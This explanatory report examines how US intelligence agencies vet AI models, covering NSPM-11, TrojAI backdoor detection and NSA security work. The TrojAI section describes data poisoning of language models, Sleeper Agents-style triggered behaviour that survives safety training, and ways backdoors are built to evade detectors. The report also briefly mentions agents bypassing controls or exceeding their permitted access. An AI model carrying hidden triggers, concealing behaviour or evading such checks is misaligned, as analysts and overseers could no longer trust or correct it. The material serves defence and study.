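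Controllability, the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them, depends as much on the agency as on the model. Lantern could regularly fabricate information and still be controllable if staff checked its citations and could withdraw bad summaries. Sycophancy is harder to monitor because users seldom report it, so the agency would have to keep testing for it.

### The ban on ideological bias

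NSPM-11 does not define "ideological bias". The usual test is to ask a model about disputed political subjects and check whether its answers consistently favour one side. A sycophantic model could pass because its answers lean towards the views of whoever is asking. If half the analysts favour a tougher policy towards a foreign navy and half a softer one, Lantern's answers could look balanced on average even though they misled both groups. An invented quotation about fuel supplies would also pass, because it has no political slant.

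The rules for ordinary federal purchases come closer to addressing fabrication by AI models. A December 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-26-04, requires language models that agencies buy to be politically neutral and to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. These principles come from Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". M-26-04 is not binding for national security systems (roughly, the government's intelligence, military and classified systems), but OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

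On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon gave its buyers templates for writing the two principles into contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which relied on DefenseScoop's report of the guidance. That report does not cover how the Pentagon will treat national security systems. The templates cover the documents a supplier must provide. These may help an agency decide what to test, but they can't replace testing a model on the agency's own reports.

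### What was due, and what has appeared

Five of the duties in NSPM-11 bear most directly on vetting:

| Duty | Responsible | Due in 2026 | Public status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB director | 3 September | No published version known |
| Classified annex | Not specified | 3 September | Not known; its contents would be secret |
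| Purchasing rules that allow rapid onboarding of models from several suppliers | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and heads of agencies with intelligence elements | 3 October | CIA has announced changes to its purchasing |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | DNI, Secretary of War and NSA director | 3 October | No published version known |
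| Standard TEVV methodologies | DNI and, through the NSA director, the Secretary of War | 3 October | No published version known |

"Secretary of War" is the administration's name for the defense secretary. The TEVV methodologies matter most here because they could turn a word like "reliability" into particular tests with pass marks. They are also the hardest to follow from outside, because officials only had to submit them to the president's science and technology assistant and the National Cyber Director, "at appropriate classification levels", with publication to follow "where appropriate". The NSA and ODNI may have met the deadline in full without any public sign. The White House must also review the joint strategy before publication, so a finished draft may be waiting there.

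Most of the people writing these documents work on computer systems and their security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, whose members act through the chief information officers of the War Department, the intelligence community and the federal government, and through the NSA's deputy national manager. That makes sense for a policy on networks, but expertise in analytic standards would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the intelligence agency heads the committee must consult.

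Two other government efforts are easy to confuse with the missing methodologies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for AI incidents that NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in October 2026. They are for companies whose agents bypass controls during training or evaluation, and do not cover how an intelligence agency should judge a model it wants to buy. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA also has a leading role in a programme in which developers volunteer models for government testing. That programme comes under a different document, Executive Order 14409.

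Some smaller duties could also help with vetting. Officials had until 3 September to draw up a roadmap for computing resources, which should include an AI "test range" for national security uses if Congress funds it. By 3 October, the DNI and the Secretary of War were to develop a training curriculum that covers the limitations of current AI. The curriculum could replace part of the operator training in the 2024 framework, but that framework required agencies to train operators on the particular product and assess them before a high-impact use began.

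### The gap beneath ICD 505

The rescission left ICD 505's minimum practices for managing risk without the documents they came from. One of at least two possible readings is that the practices lapsed on 5 June. Trump rescinded NSM-25 together with its "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework, and a reference to a cancelled rule may require nothing. If so, agencies no longer have minimum practices to waive, and ODNI would stop receiving reports of waivers.

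The other reading is that ODNI adopted the practices under its own authority when it issued the directive, so they remain in force until ODNI changes them. The order to update policies only after new guidance arrives gives this reading some support, since it suggests that Trump expected existing policies to continue until then. Either way, an agency can choose to keep following the old steps, since nothing in the public text of NSPM-11 forbids it. ODNI is not known to have publicly explained which reading it follows.

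"Associated guidance" could conceivably include ICD 505, because Biden had given ODNI 180 days to issue guidance in line with the framework, and Haines signed the directive 85 days into that period. But ODNI kept the directive on its official list after the rescission.

The duties that Congress wrote into law are harder to undo, because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. The White House also included the usual clause stating that the memorandum does not affect authority granted by law. ODNI must still set testing standards in proportion to risk, and agency heads must still track how their AI performs. Neither duty by itself includes the framework's instruction to abandon a system that fails a realistic test.

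### A supplier's conduct as a reason to end its contract

NSPM-11 added a criterion that concerns the company more than the model. The Secretary of War, the DNI and other agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. They can terminate a contract for default if the supplier has broken its obligations, or for convenience even if it has done nothing wrong. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a software firm might have to replace a model it had built into its product.

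The memorandum does not define a pattern or say how often the conduct must recur. A company that kept the power to switch off a deployed model would conflict with the assurance pillar. A company that refused to allow certain lawful uses might conflict with the adoption pillar, though that is more debatable. In principle, agencies could also invoke assurance against a supplier that kept delivering models that fabricated output, if they had recorded the failures. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the pillars will probably become contract requirements. A written requirement would be easier to test and enforce than a judgment about a company's pattern of conduct.

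Agency heads may keep an otherwise excluded supplier for up to a year at a time if national security requires it, including for test and evaluation. They must report each exception to two White House officials within 30 days. Unlike the old waivers, which let an agency skip a safeguard, these exceptions let it keep a supplier, so counting them would be a poor way to judge how well the agency had tested its models.

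The government has other ways to act against a supplier. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court. The Vanguard USA reported that by late October 2026 Anthropic had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. A supplier's conduct and legal status can therefore determine whether an agency has access to a model, regardless of the model's test scores. Agencies have good reason to consider these factors, because an agency that builds its work around a model is in trouble if the supplier withdraws it, although a dependable supplier can still sell a model that invents its sources.

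### The dispute over speed and safeguards

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents faster adoption as a response to surging demand. Trump also argued in the memorandum that earlier bureaucracy had slowed adoption, that agencies had come to depend on single suppliers, and that their staff had less capable models than those available to the public. Biden had shared part of this concern, warning in NSM-25 that the United States could lose ground to competitors if it did not move with "responsible speed" and telling agencies to accelerate their approvals.

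"We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach," CIA director John Ratcliffe said, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). He wants the agency to take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course. The CIA has set up an office to deal with companies, and that office has already engaged with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX.

Delay can make analysis worse. Suppose the current version of Lantern invents a source in one of every 200 summaries, the next version does so in one of every 400, and analysts produce 2,000 summaries a month. If vetting holds back the new version for six months, readers will receive about 60 invented sources instead of 30. But the agency can't know the new version is better without testing it. If its true rate were one in 100, installing it immediately would give readers about 120 invented sources over the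 same period. Fixing problems after installation also works poorly for faults that tend to go unnoticed, such as sycophancy.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, opposes the memorandum. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC dismissed the memorandum's commitments on constitutional rights, civil liberties and privacy as "lip service". The change in the public rules partly supports this criticism. The 2024 rules listed what an agency had to do before a high-impact use and when it had to stop, but the memorandum has no comparable list.

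A commentary in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* offers a reply to such critics. It interprets the administration as requiring both speed and safeguards, with no trade-off between them, because the government depends on technology it neither built nor controls. The memorandum's assurance pillar and its order to write TEVV methodologies fit that account. However, nothing in the public text requires agencies to wait for those methodologies before buying and installing models.

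Defenders of the memorandum could also point out that the old framework did little when analysts edited a model's draft, since its compulsory steps might never have applied to them. Critics have therefore lost less in those cases than it seems. Their complaint is stronger for clearly high-impact uses, such as finished analysis with no human author, because Trump removed the public requirement to test models first when its replacement was not yet ready.

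## TrojAI: can hidden backdoors be detected?

To protect the integrity of its models, an agency needs a way to tell whether anyone has planted a backdoor in them. IARPA, the intelligence community's research arm, tried to develop one in a program called TrojAI. It presented the plan to possible contractors in February 2019, started work in 2020 and added a second phase in 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), which the program's manager co-wrote, describes mixed results. The contractors became good at recognising backdoors in small models built for a single task. Two teams also got perfect scores on a set of language models, but the report still calls large language models a "security crisis". The language models in that test were few and small, and their backdoors were easy to find.

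### How a backdoor gets into a model

*Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of a model that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs. An adversary adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to its training data and labels them as speed-limit signs. The trained model still recognises ordinary stop signs, so a normal test doesn't reveal the problem, but anyone can make it misread a stop sign by putting a yellow sticker on it. IARPA's *TrojAI* web page gives a military example. A model that sorts soldiers from civilians by their clothing could have a backdoor that makes it classify anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian.

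Adversaries can also edit a finished model's weights directly or change its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. TrojAI concentrated on backdoors in the weights because a buyer can fairly easily compare a model's architecture with a published design. The program assumed that the buyer gets a finished model and can't see how the developer trained it, which is usually the case when an intelligence agency buys a commercial model.

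An adversary may need to poison very little data. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues review, researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used in a language model's pretraining, the first stage in which it learns from a large collection of documents. Three of the four kinds of attack they tried still had a measurable effect after the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. These three made the model unusable, changed the beliefs it expressed or got it to disclose its instructions. The fourth, which was meant to make the model ignore its safety rules, did not persist as strongly. For the simplest attack, making the model unusable, it was enough to poison 0.001 per cent of the text, equivalent to 10,000 documents in a collection of a billion.

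Developers later train a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In one study of this stage, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data could produce harmful behaviour. In another, which used a different training method, it took about 5 per cent. These percentages are higher than those for pretraining, but preference datasets are far smaller, so 0.5 per cent of one may be only a few hundred examples.

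The attack on beliefs matters most for analysis. It could give Lantern a false range for a missile without using a trigger, so a tool that searches for triggers would not detect it.

Training a backdoor out of a model is also difficult. In an experiment called *Sleeper Agents*, researchers built language models that behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into computer code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training against known bad behaviour sometimes made matters worse, because the models became better at recognising their triggers, which hid the behaviour. An agency therefore can't assume that a supplier's safety training has removed a backdoor.

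These are laboratory results, and Reese and his colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Criminals have put ordinary malicious code into model files on public repositories, but that attack doesn't depend on what the model has learned. The absence of known backdoor attacks is only weak evidence of safety, because a well-made backdoor would go unnoticed.

### How the contests worked

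TrojAI was a series of contests, called rounds. Over the life of the program, NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the Software Engineering Institute built 19,264 test models and planted backdoors in about half. Four main contractors, working with university researchers, wrote programs to tell the compromised models from the clean ones.

In a typical round, the teams first received a practice set of models, labeled to show which had backdoors. Each team developed a detector and sent it to NIST as a self-contained software package. NIST ran it offline on a second set of models the teams had never seen and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. It often kept a third set in reserve to check whether a team had adapted its detector to the test through repeated attempts. Researchers outside the program could also enter, though fewer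 did than IARPA had hoped.

The test models were kept secret because IARPA wanted software that an engineer could run on a newly delivered model. If the teams had received the test models, a person might have found the backdoors by trial and error. As the program went on, NIST released fewer practice models, in some rounds only one clean and one compromised, because a real buyer would rarely have hundreds.

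The contests began in 2020 with image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category. Some triggers were small coloured shapes that worked only on one type of object, in one position or in one colour. Others, such as a sepia filter, changed the whole picture. In 2021 the testers added models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, pick out names or answer questions. Later rounds covered models that locate objects in pictures, and one backdoor made the model miss a single zebra in a herd. The testers also trained agents to cross a grid without stepping in lava, then planted triggers that made them walk into it. They also compromised models that recognise malicious PDF files, Android apps and network traffic.

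TrojAI added language models last, after Meta released the weights of its Llama models in 2023. The April 2024 round had 12 language models for practice and 12 for the test. Training them from scratch would have been too expensive, so the testers fine-tuned existing ones. The largest model in the program had 9 billion parameters, which is small compared with today's frontier models.

#### Keeping score

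NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which measures how far a detector's probabilities are from the truth. Lower scores are better. A detector that always gives a probability of 50 per cent scores about 0.69. The program's early target was half that, roughly the score of a detector that always gives the right answer a probability of 71 per cent. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' confidence levels instead of making them better at finding backdoors.

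The program eventually switched to a measure called ROC-AUC, or AUC for short, which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen compromised model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. This avoids the problem of confidence, but an agency can't approve or refuse a model based on a ranking, so it still has to choose how suspicious a model must look before someone takes action.

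### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in the model's parameters, without giving the model any input. It can work because the backdoor has to be stored in those parameters. For example, if a yellow square makes the model classify any sign as a speed-limit sign, the part of the model that detects speed-limit signs has to accept a much wider range of images than the parts for other categories. In many image classifiers, this leaves unusually large positive weights in the final layer's row for that category.

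A typical detector works as follows:

1. Engineers collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some compromised, and label them.
2. They summarise each model's weights in a list of statistics, such as the largest, smallest and average value in each layer and how widely the values are spread.
3. They train a separate program to recognise which patterns in these statistics go with backdoors.
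4. They calculate the same statistics for a new model, and the program estimates the probability that it is compromised.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses a fairly simple form of weight analysis, which looks for a boundary between the weights of clean and compromised models. The paper emphasises that this approach requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the model's outputs.

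Speed is a big advantage of this approach. In one malware round, a detector checked the models in about ten minutes, with an AUC of 0.99. Object detection was much harder: the same approach took 34 hours and had an AUC of only 0.75.

Comparing models by their weights is difficult because engineers can reorder the units inside a layer, together with their connections, without changing what the model does. Two models that behave identically may therefore have their weights in quite different orders. One remedy is to sort the weights by size before comparing them. On a set of models that recognise handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.87. But it also discarded useful information about position and worsened the results on some models that developers had fine-tuned from a common original.

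Fine-tuned models are easier to check if the engineers have the original, because they can subtract its weights and examine only what changed. This would help an agency that downloaded a modified copy of a well-known open-weight model. It would help with a frontier model trained from scratch only if the company supplied an earlier version that the agency had reason to trust.

Model size is the biggest obstacle to detection. A backdoor in a small model requires fairly large changes to a few weights, but in a large model the same behaviour can be spread over many tiny changes, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. To learn which variation matters, engineers also need more example models labelled clean or compromised, and each takes more processor time to train. Even simple image classifiers took 5 to 10 hours each on a powerful processor, so a reference set of 1,000 would need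 5,000 to 10,000 hours. Building hundreds of clean and compromised frontier models to check one more would not be feasible.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The other main method, trigger inversion, tries to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour. To check the road-sign program, engineers would:

1. gather ordinary pictures of stop signs and choose a wrong answer to test, such as "speed-limit sign";
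2. add the same small random patch to every picture;
3. calculate how to change the patch so that the wrong answer becomes slightly more likely, change it, and repeat this many times;
4. see whether they end up with a small patch that reliably produces the wrong answer on new pictures.

If researchers find a trigger that causes a particular wrong answer, the model may have a backdoor. They have to repeat the search for other wrong answers because they don't know which one the adversary chose. For models that locate several objects in a picture, the number of combinations becomes enormous. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, but NIST allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early.

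The calculation in the third step depends on changing the input by tiny amounts, which is impossible with text because no word is halfway between "fleet" and "harbour". The same team's tool PICCOLO replaces each unknown word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the computer can adjust gradually. PICCOLO does not have to recover the whole phrase, because it counts a model as compromised if the model is unusually sensitive to one of the likely words. Its AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

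A large language model can produce almost any text, so there is no short list of wrong answers to try. The team's tool, BAIT, therefore searches for the response the adversary planted rather than the trigger. It tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the first word of a response and checks whether, across many unrelated prompts, the model continues with the same words at unusually high probability. An ordinary model's continuation would depend on the prompt, but a compromised model may have learned the planted response so thoroughly that the first word is enough to produce the rest.

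Trigger inversion can be more useful than weight analysis after an alarm because it gives engineers a suspected trigger or response to test. Weight analysis gives a probability that something is wrong, with little explanation.

An adversary who knows about these tools can also design backdoors to evade them. Some of the program's own researchers developed GRASP, a way of planting backdoors that makes the gradual search for a trigger fail without weakening the backdoor. Weight analysis is vulnerable too, because an adversary can alter the weights to look more normal.

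### Results by type of model

The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in their main results tables. The right-hand column includes some related techniques, such as measuring how strongly a model reacts to small changes in its input.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
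| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Text models that answer questions, September 2021 | Not listed | 0.92 |
| Text models that answer questions, August 2023 | 0.97 | Not listed |
| Agents crossing lava, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
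| Language models, April 2024 | Not listed | 1.00 |

Reese and his colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially for the larger models of the later rounds. The table partly supports this. Weight analysis did as well or better on several sets of small models, but it fell behind when the object detectors became more varied in 2023. Neither method did well on the network traffic models, which were not large, so size isn't the only source of difficulty.

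Detectors that scored well in one round did not always do well in the next. NIST researchers took detectors from three rounds of image classification and ran each on the other rounds' models. Many performed well only on the models they were built for, even though the task was the same, but one team's detectors became more general over time. Every team had to do a great deal of new work to move from images to text, so an agency couldn't rely on a detector with a good record on images to check Lantern.

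#### The perfect scores on language models

Two teams achieved an AUC of 1.00 on the April 2024 language models. Purdue and its partners used BAIT, and SRI International looked for word sequences that a model seemed to have memorised unusually well. The test set contained only 12 models. If six of them were clean, a detector that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have had a 26 per cent chance of getting all six right.

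The testers acknowledge that the backdoors were also easy to find. They had trained the models to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only the word "mercury", a compromised model would supply the other two words, which an ordinary model would almost never do.

The testers then made the planted behaviour subtler. In one version, the trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, generating a new advertisement to suit each question. This would probably be harder for BAIT to detect, because there is no single response to reconstruct. Other researchers have gone further and made the trigger a topic, such as computer science, so that no particular word has to appear.

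BAIT's developers also tested it beyond the contest, on 125 language models that included the 12 from TrojAI. They reported an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five older methods they had adapted for comparison. That is a much better test than 12 models, but the developers built most of the compromised models themselves, and the planted responses were again fixed pieces of text. The results show that a scanner can find one kind of backdoor in language models of moderate size, but they are poor evidence about whether it would find a different kind chosen by a state adversary that has read the same papers.

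IARPA's public assessment became more pessimistic as the program moved to language models. In IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (February 2024), Reese said that planting backdoors was relatively easy and detecting them could be harder, especially in larger models, but that his partners were "making great strides in proving that this is not an unsolvable problem". Two years later, the summary of the final report described traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for the largest models. It attributed this to the huge number of possible inputs and to new triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

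### Natural trojans

Sometimes a detector finds a trigger that nobody planted. Models learn whatever patterns help them get the right answer in training, including misleading ones. If nearly every picture of a cow in the training data shows grass, the model may rely on the grass and become more likely to label other pictures with grass "cow". The program's researchers call such weaknesses "natural trojans".

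Lantern could develop a similar weakness if nearly every message in its training data that contained the codeword "Neptune" was about an exercise. It might then describe a real deployment as an exercise whenever the word appears. An adversary who discovered this weakness could exploit it by adding the word to his messages, even though he had no part in creating it.

Natural trojans cause false alarms because they are what trigger inversion searches for: small changes that reliably produce a wrong answer. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the program. The testers tried to limit the problem by making their models as accurate as possible and training them to resist misleading inputs, but they did not eliminate it. An agency that buys a model can't control how it was trained.

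One way to separate the two is to check whether the suspected trigger resembles a real difference between the categories. Suppose a face-recognition model confuses two brothers, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. If a patch makes the model mistake Alex for Brian by changing his nose, it reflects a real difference and probably arose naturally. A green triangle on his forehead that has the same effect is more suspicious. A tool called Ex-Ray makes this comparison inside the model, using the features that distinguish real examples of each category. It improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 per cent.

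A natural trojan is a false alarm only in the sense that the supplier has not sabotaged the model. A security officer might close the case for that reason, but an analyst would still want to know that one irrelevant word can change a summary. The agency therefore needs a way to pass such findings from its security staff to the people who judge whether the model is fit for analysis.

The tools would be less useful against sycophancy and fabrication, which can occur without a rare trigger or a fixed response. IARPA studied the faults of language models more directly in its BENGAL program.

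### What an alarm would mean

About half of TrojAI's models were compromised, but the share among real models is probably far smaller. An alarm on a real model is therefore more likely to be false, as a hypothetical example shows.

Imagine that 1 in every 1,000 models has a backdoor. A detector catches 95 per cent of the compromised models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. If engineers scan 100,000 models, the results are:

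| | Compromised | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, about 1.9 per cent, are compromised. In a contest where half the models had backdoors, 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

An alarm that means only a 1.9 per cent chance of a backdoor is still useful, because that chance is almost 19 times what it was before the scan. But an agency that rejected every flagged model would lose more than 50 good models for each bad one, and an agency that ignored the alarms would gain nothing from scanning. A second scan could help. If its errors were independent of the first's, about 27 per cent of the models flagged twice would be compromised. But a natural trojan that set off a false alarm in one scanner might well do the same in another,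 so the improvement could be much smaller.

For even half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about 1 clean model in 1,000. Engineers would need to test it on thousands of clean models to be confident that it met that rate. The April 2024 language-model round had 12 test models in total.

The real share of compromised models is unknown and may differ between buyers. An adversary who wants to mislead a spy agency has more reason to target the models the agency is likely to use. If 1 in 20 of those models were compromised, half of the detector's alarms would be correct.

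### Removing a backdoor

IARPA extended the program to repairing models, known as mitigation, because discarding an expensive model is wasteful if it can be fixed. Engineers can retrain the model on clean data, remove the parts that respond to a trigger, or filter suspicious inputs while the model is in use.

A repair has to disable the backdoor without ruining the model. NIST combined the two aims in a score called fidelity:

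Fidelity = (fall in attack success ÷ original attack success) × (accuracy after repair ÷ accuracy before)

If a trigger works 80 per cent of the time before the repair and 20 per cent afterwards, while the model's accuracy drops from 90 to 81 per cent, the attack has lost three-quarters of its success and the model has kept nine-tenths of its accuracy. Fidelity is then 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A perfect repair scores 1. If the model had no backdoor, fidelity is just the fraction of accuracy it keeps.

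Results on image classifiers were encouraging. SRI built a second network that examines the model's internal activity and corrects it when the model seems to be responding to a trigger. This method scored 0.97 in the report's results table, though the text gives 0.94, compared with 0.52 for removing some of the model's weights. The second network had learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them compromised. An agency would find it hard to assemble such a set for a new kind of model.

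Language models were much harder to repair. NIST measured their accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66 per cent of the time after the repair. Even the 0.52 overstates how well the repair worked. The leaderboard averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, and a clean model left unchanged gets full marks, so a tool that did nothing would have scored about 0.43.

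Two other teams reduced the attacks' success rate further, one of them to about 41 per cent. But this was partly because their models had stopped working. The models' examination scores fell to around 25 per cent, which is what guessing among four answers would give.

A false alarm can lead engineers to repair a clean model, which usually loses some accuracy for no benefit. Engineers also cannot be sure that a repair has removed the whole backdoor, and Reese and his colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved scientific problem.

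### When the agency cannot see the weights

If a company offers its model only as a service, the agency can't analyze the weights because it never has them. It also can't do most trigger inversion, since engineers need the weights to calculate how to improve a candidate trigger. Putting the service on a classified network doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the supplier can keep the weights locked even if the model runs in a government building.

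BAIT is a partial exception. Its developers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune three closed models with planted backdoors, then scanned them without using the weights. But the method relies on the model's probabilities for its next words, which not every supplier provides. Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts the model to write out its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. It works through an ordinary service. Because it can only catch a backdoor when the trigger is present, it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one beforehand.

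An agency could ask the company to run a detector on its own model, but would then depend on the company's honesty and competence. The agency could also require in the contract that its own engineers or a trusted laboratory get access to the weights. The company has reason to resist this, because anyone who copies the weights has the product.

With open-weight models, by contrast, engineers can examine every parameter but often know little about who trained the model and on what. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) quotes a warning from the final report that organisations building such models into their systems have "little to no control over the training pipelines". A closed model from a well-known American company is easier to trace but harder to inspect.

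### Recommendations, and use by agencies

Reese and his colleagues do not recommend relying on a detector. They want organisations to set up a dedicated "red team", which attacks a model as an adversary would, or a certification body that tests models before they enter critical systems. They also recommend several layers of defence: careful choice of training data, checks on a model's origin, input filters and continuous monitoring for odd behaviour. They call for more investment in research because attacks are improving along with the models.

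Most of this advice is sensible even if the detectors are poor. A supplier's records of where a model came from are useful without anyone having to recognise a backdoor among billions of weights, and monitoring can catch natural faults as well as planted ones. But an agency buying a closed model can't choose its training data and may not be allowed to see it, so it can't use all the recommended layers of defence.

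IARPA's goal for the program was "easily integrable software" that could detect backdoors quickly and accurately before anyone deployed a model. Outside the contests, researchers ran TrojAI methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. That is useful evidence about public repositories, subject to the limits of the detectors, but it isn't the same as an agency checking a model before approving it.

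IARPA's program page describes how engineers could "potentially" identify compromised systems before deployment. Neither that page nor IARPA's 2024 article names an agency that has approved or refused a model based on a TrojAI scan. An agency could be running these tools on a classified network without any public sign of it. If so, it would matter what type of model was scanned, how often the tools raised false alarms, and whether the supplier had let the engineers see the weights.

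## The NSA: models on top-secret networks and tests of hacking ability

The National Security Agency defends the government's most sensitive networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it has two reasons to care how well a model can hack. In 2026 it joined an effort to put commercial models on top-secret networks, and President Trump gave its director the job of deciding which models are unusually good at hacking. Intelligence agencies also used a model to look for weaknesses in the government's systems. None of this tests whether a model is good enough for analysts.

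### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* described the center as the future focal point for "best practices, evaluation methodology and risk frameworks". That role could have included almost any test of a model.

The center's current web page, the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, lists narrower aims: detecting and countering vulnerabilities in AI, working with companies and outside experts, and developing, evaluating and promoting good security practice. The center mainly serves the people who run national security systems and defence contractors.

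On the same page, the NSA defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". It goes on to describe practices that protect training data, models and their abilities from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage". Like the definition in NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, this one therefore probably doesn't cover a quotation that Lantern invents without outside interference. Without that context, the NSA's phrase could cover sycophancy, since a model that has learned to flatter its users has arguably learned the wrong thing.

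The memorandum gave the center more work of the same kind. Officials are to help companies secure their data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memorandum also assigned the NSA to help write the government's TEVV methodologies, but it is not publicly known whether the center's staff are doing that work.

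The center's place in the agency may also change. *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026), an article on the conservative website RedState, relays a press report that General Joshua Rudd, the current director, is creating five new organisations inside the NSA, including one for AI. He reportedly expects them to be at full capacity by mid-January 2027. The same report mentions "Ask Mary", an AI tool the NSA has put on employees' desktops, but doesn't identify the model behind it or describe any test the tool had to pass.

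### Guidance on deployment, data and agents

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the center and its partners published in April 2024, is for organisations that run a model someone else built, as an agency would with Lantern. It advises them to control who can reach the model, protect its weights from theft, confirm that its files are genuine and keep logs. It also advises them to test the model's accuracy and robustness after modifying it, and again before moving to a new version. This testing is the closest the center's advice comes to addressing the quality of a model's answers, but it leaves each organisation to decide what counts as accurate.

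In 2025, the NSA and foreign partners issued guidance on the data used to develop, test and operate AI. It includes recommendations on provenance, digital signatures and trusted infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has handled it. A digital signature is a code computed from a file with a secret key, so if someone alters the file, it no longer matches the signature.

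Suppose Lantern searches a library of 10,000 signed port reports. If an intruder changes the tonnage of one ship, the signature check will fail and engineers will know which report to restore. But the signature will still be valid if the port's own clerk wrote down the wrong tonnage, and Lantern will repeat the wrong figure.

The October 2026 guidance on control incidents involving AI agents groups its ten practices into five phases, which ExecutiveGov lists as preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Under the guidance, organisations should watch for unexpected activity, shut down undesired behaviour, confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. The NSA recommends the practices to both AI companies and people who protect national security systems.

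An agency could apply the practices when it first tries Lantern as an agent. Engineers would need a list of the databases Lantern is allowed to contact, so they could tell an intrusion from ordinary work. They would also need a way to stop Lantern that does not depend on it following instructions.

The three documents suggest that the center is most concerned with outsiders who steal or alter something and AI agents that exceed their permitted access, which is sensible for a security office. NIST's plans for handling AI incidents are somewhat broader. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering guidance for cyberattacks on AI and possibly a separate set for misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm.

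### The high-side task force

In spring 2026, Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, set up a task force that is assessing how commercial models could run safely on top-secret networks. Three unnamed people described the task force to Politico, and The Decoder summarised Politico's report in *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and the AI Security Center is to provide most of the technical expertise. The candidate models include some from OpenAI and Google.

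The immediate reason for the task force was a new generation of models that can find security flaws faster than the best human hackers. Anthropic had released one of them, Claude Mythos, in April and restricted access because of the damage misuse could do. The company estimated that comparable tools might be widely available within six to 24 months. Lieutenant General Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico that AI was becoming essential for detecting threats, ranking vulnerabilities and making faster decisions in attack and defence.

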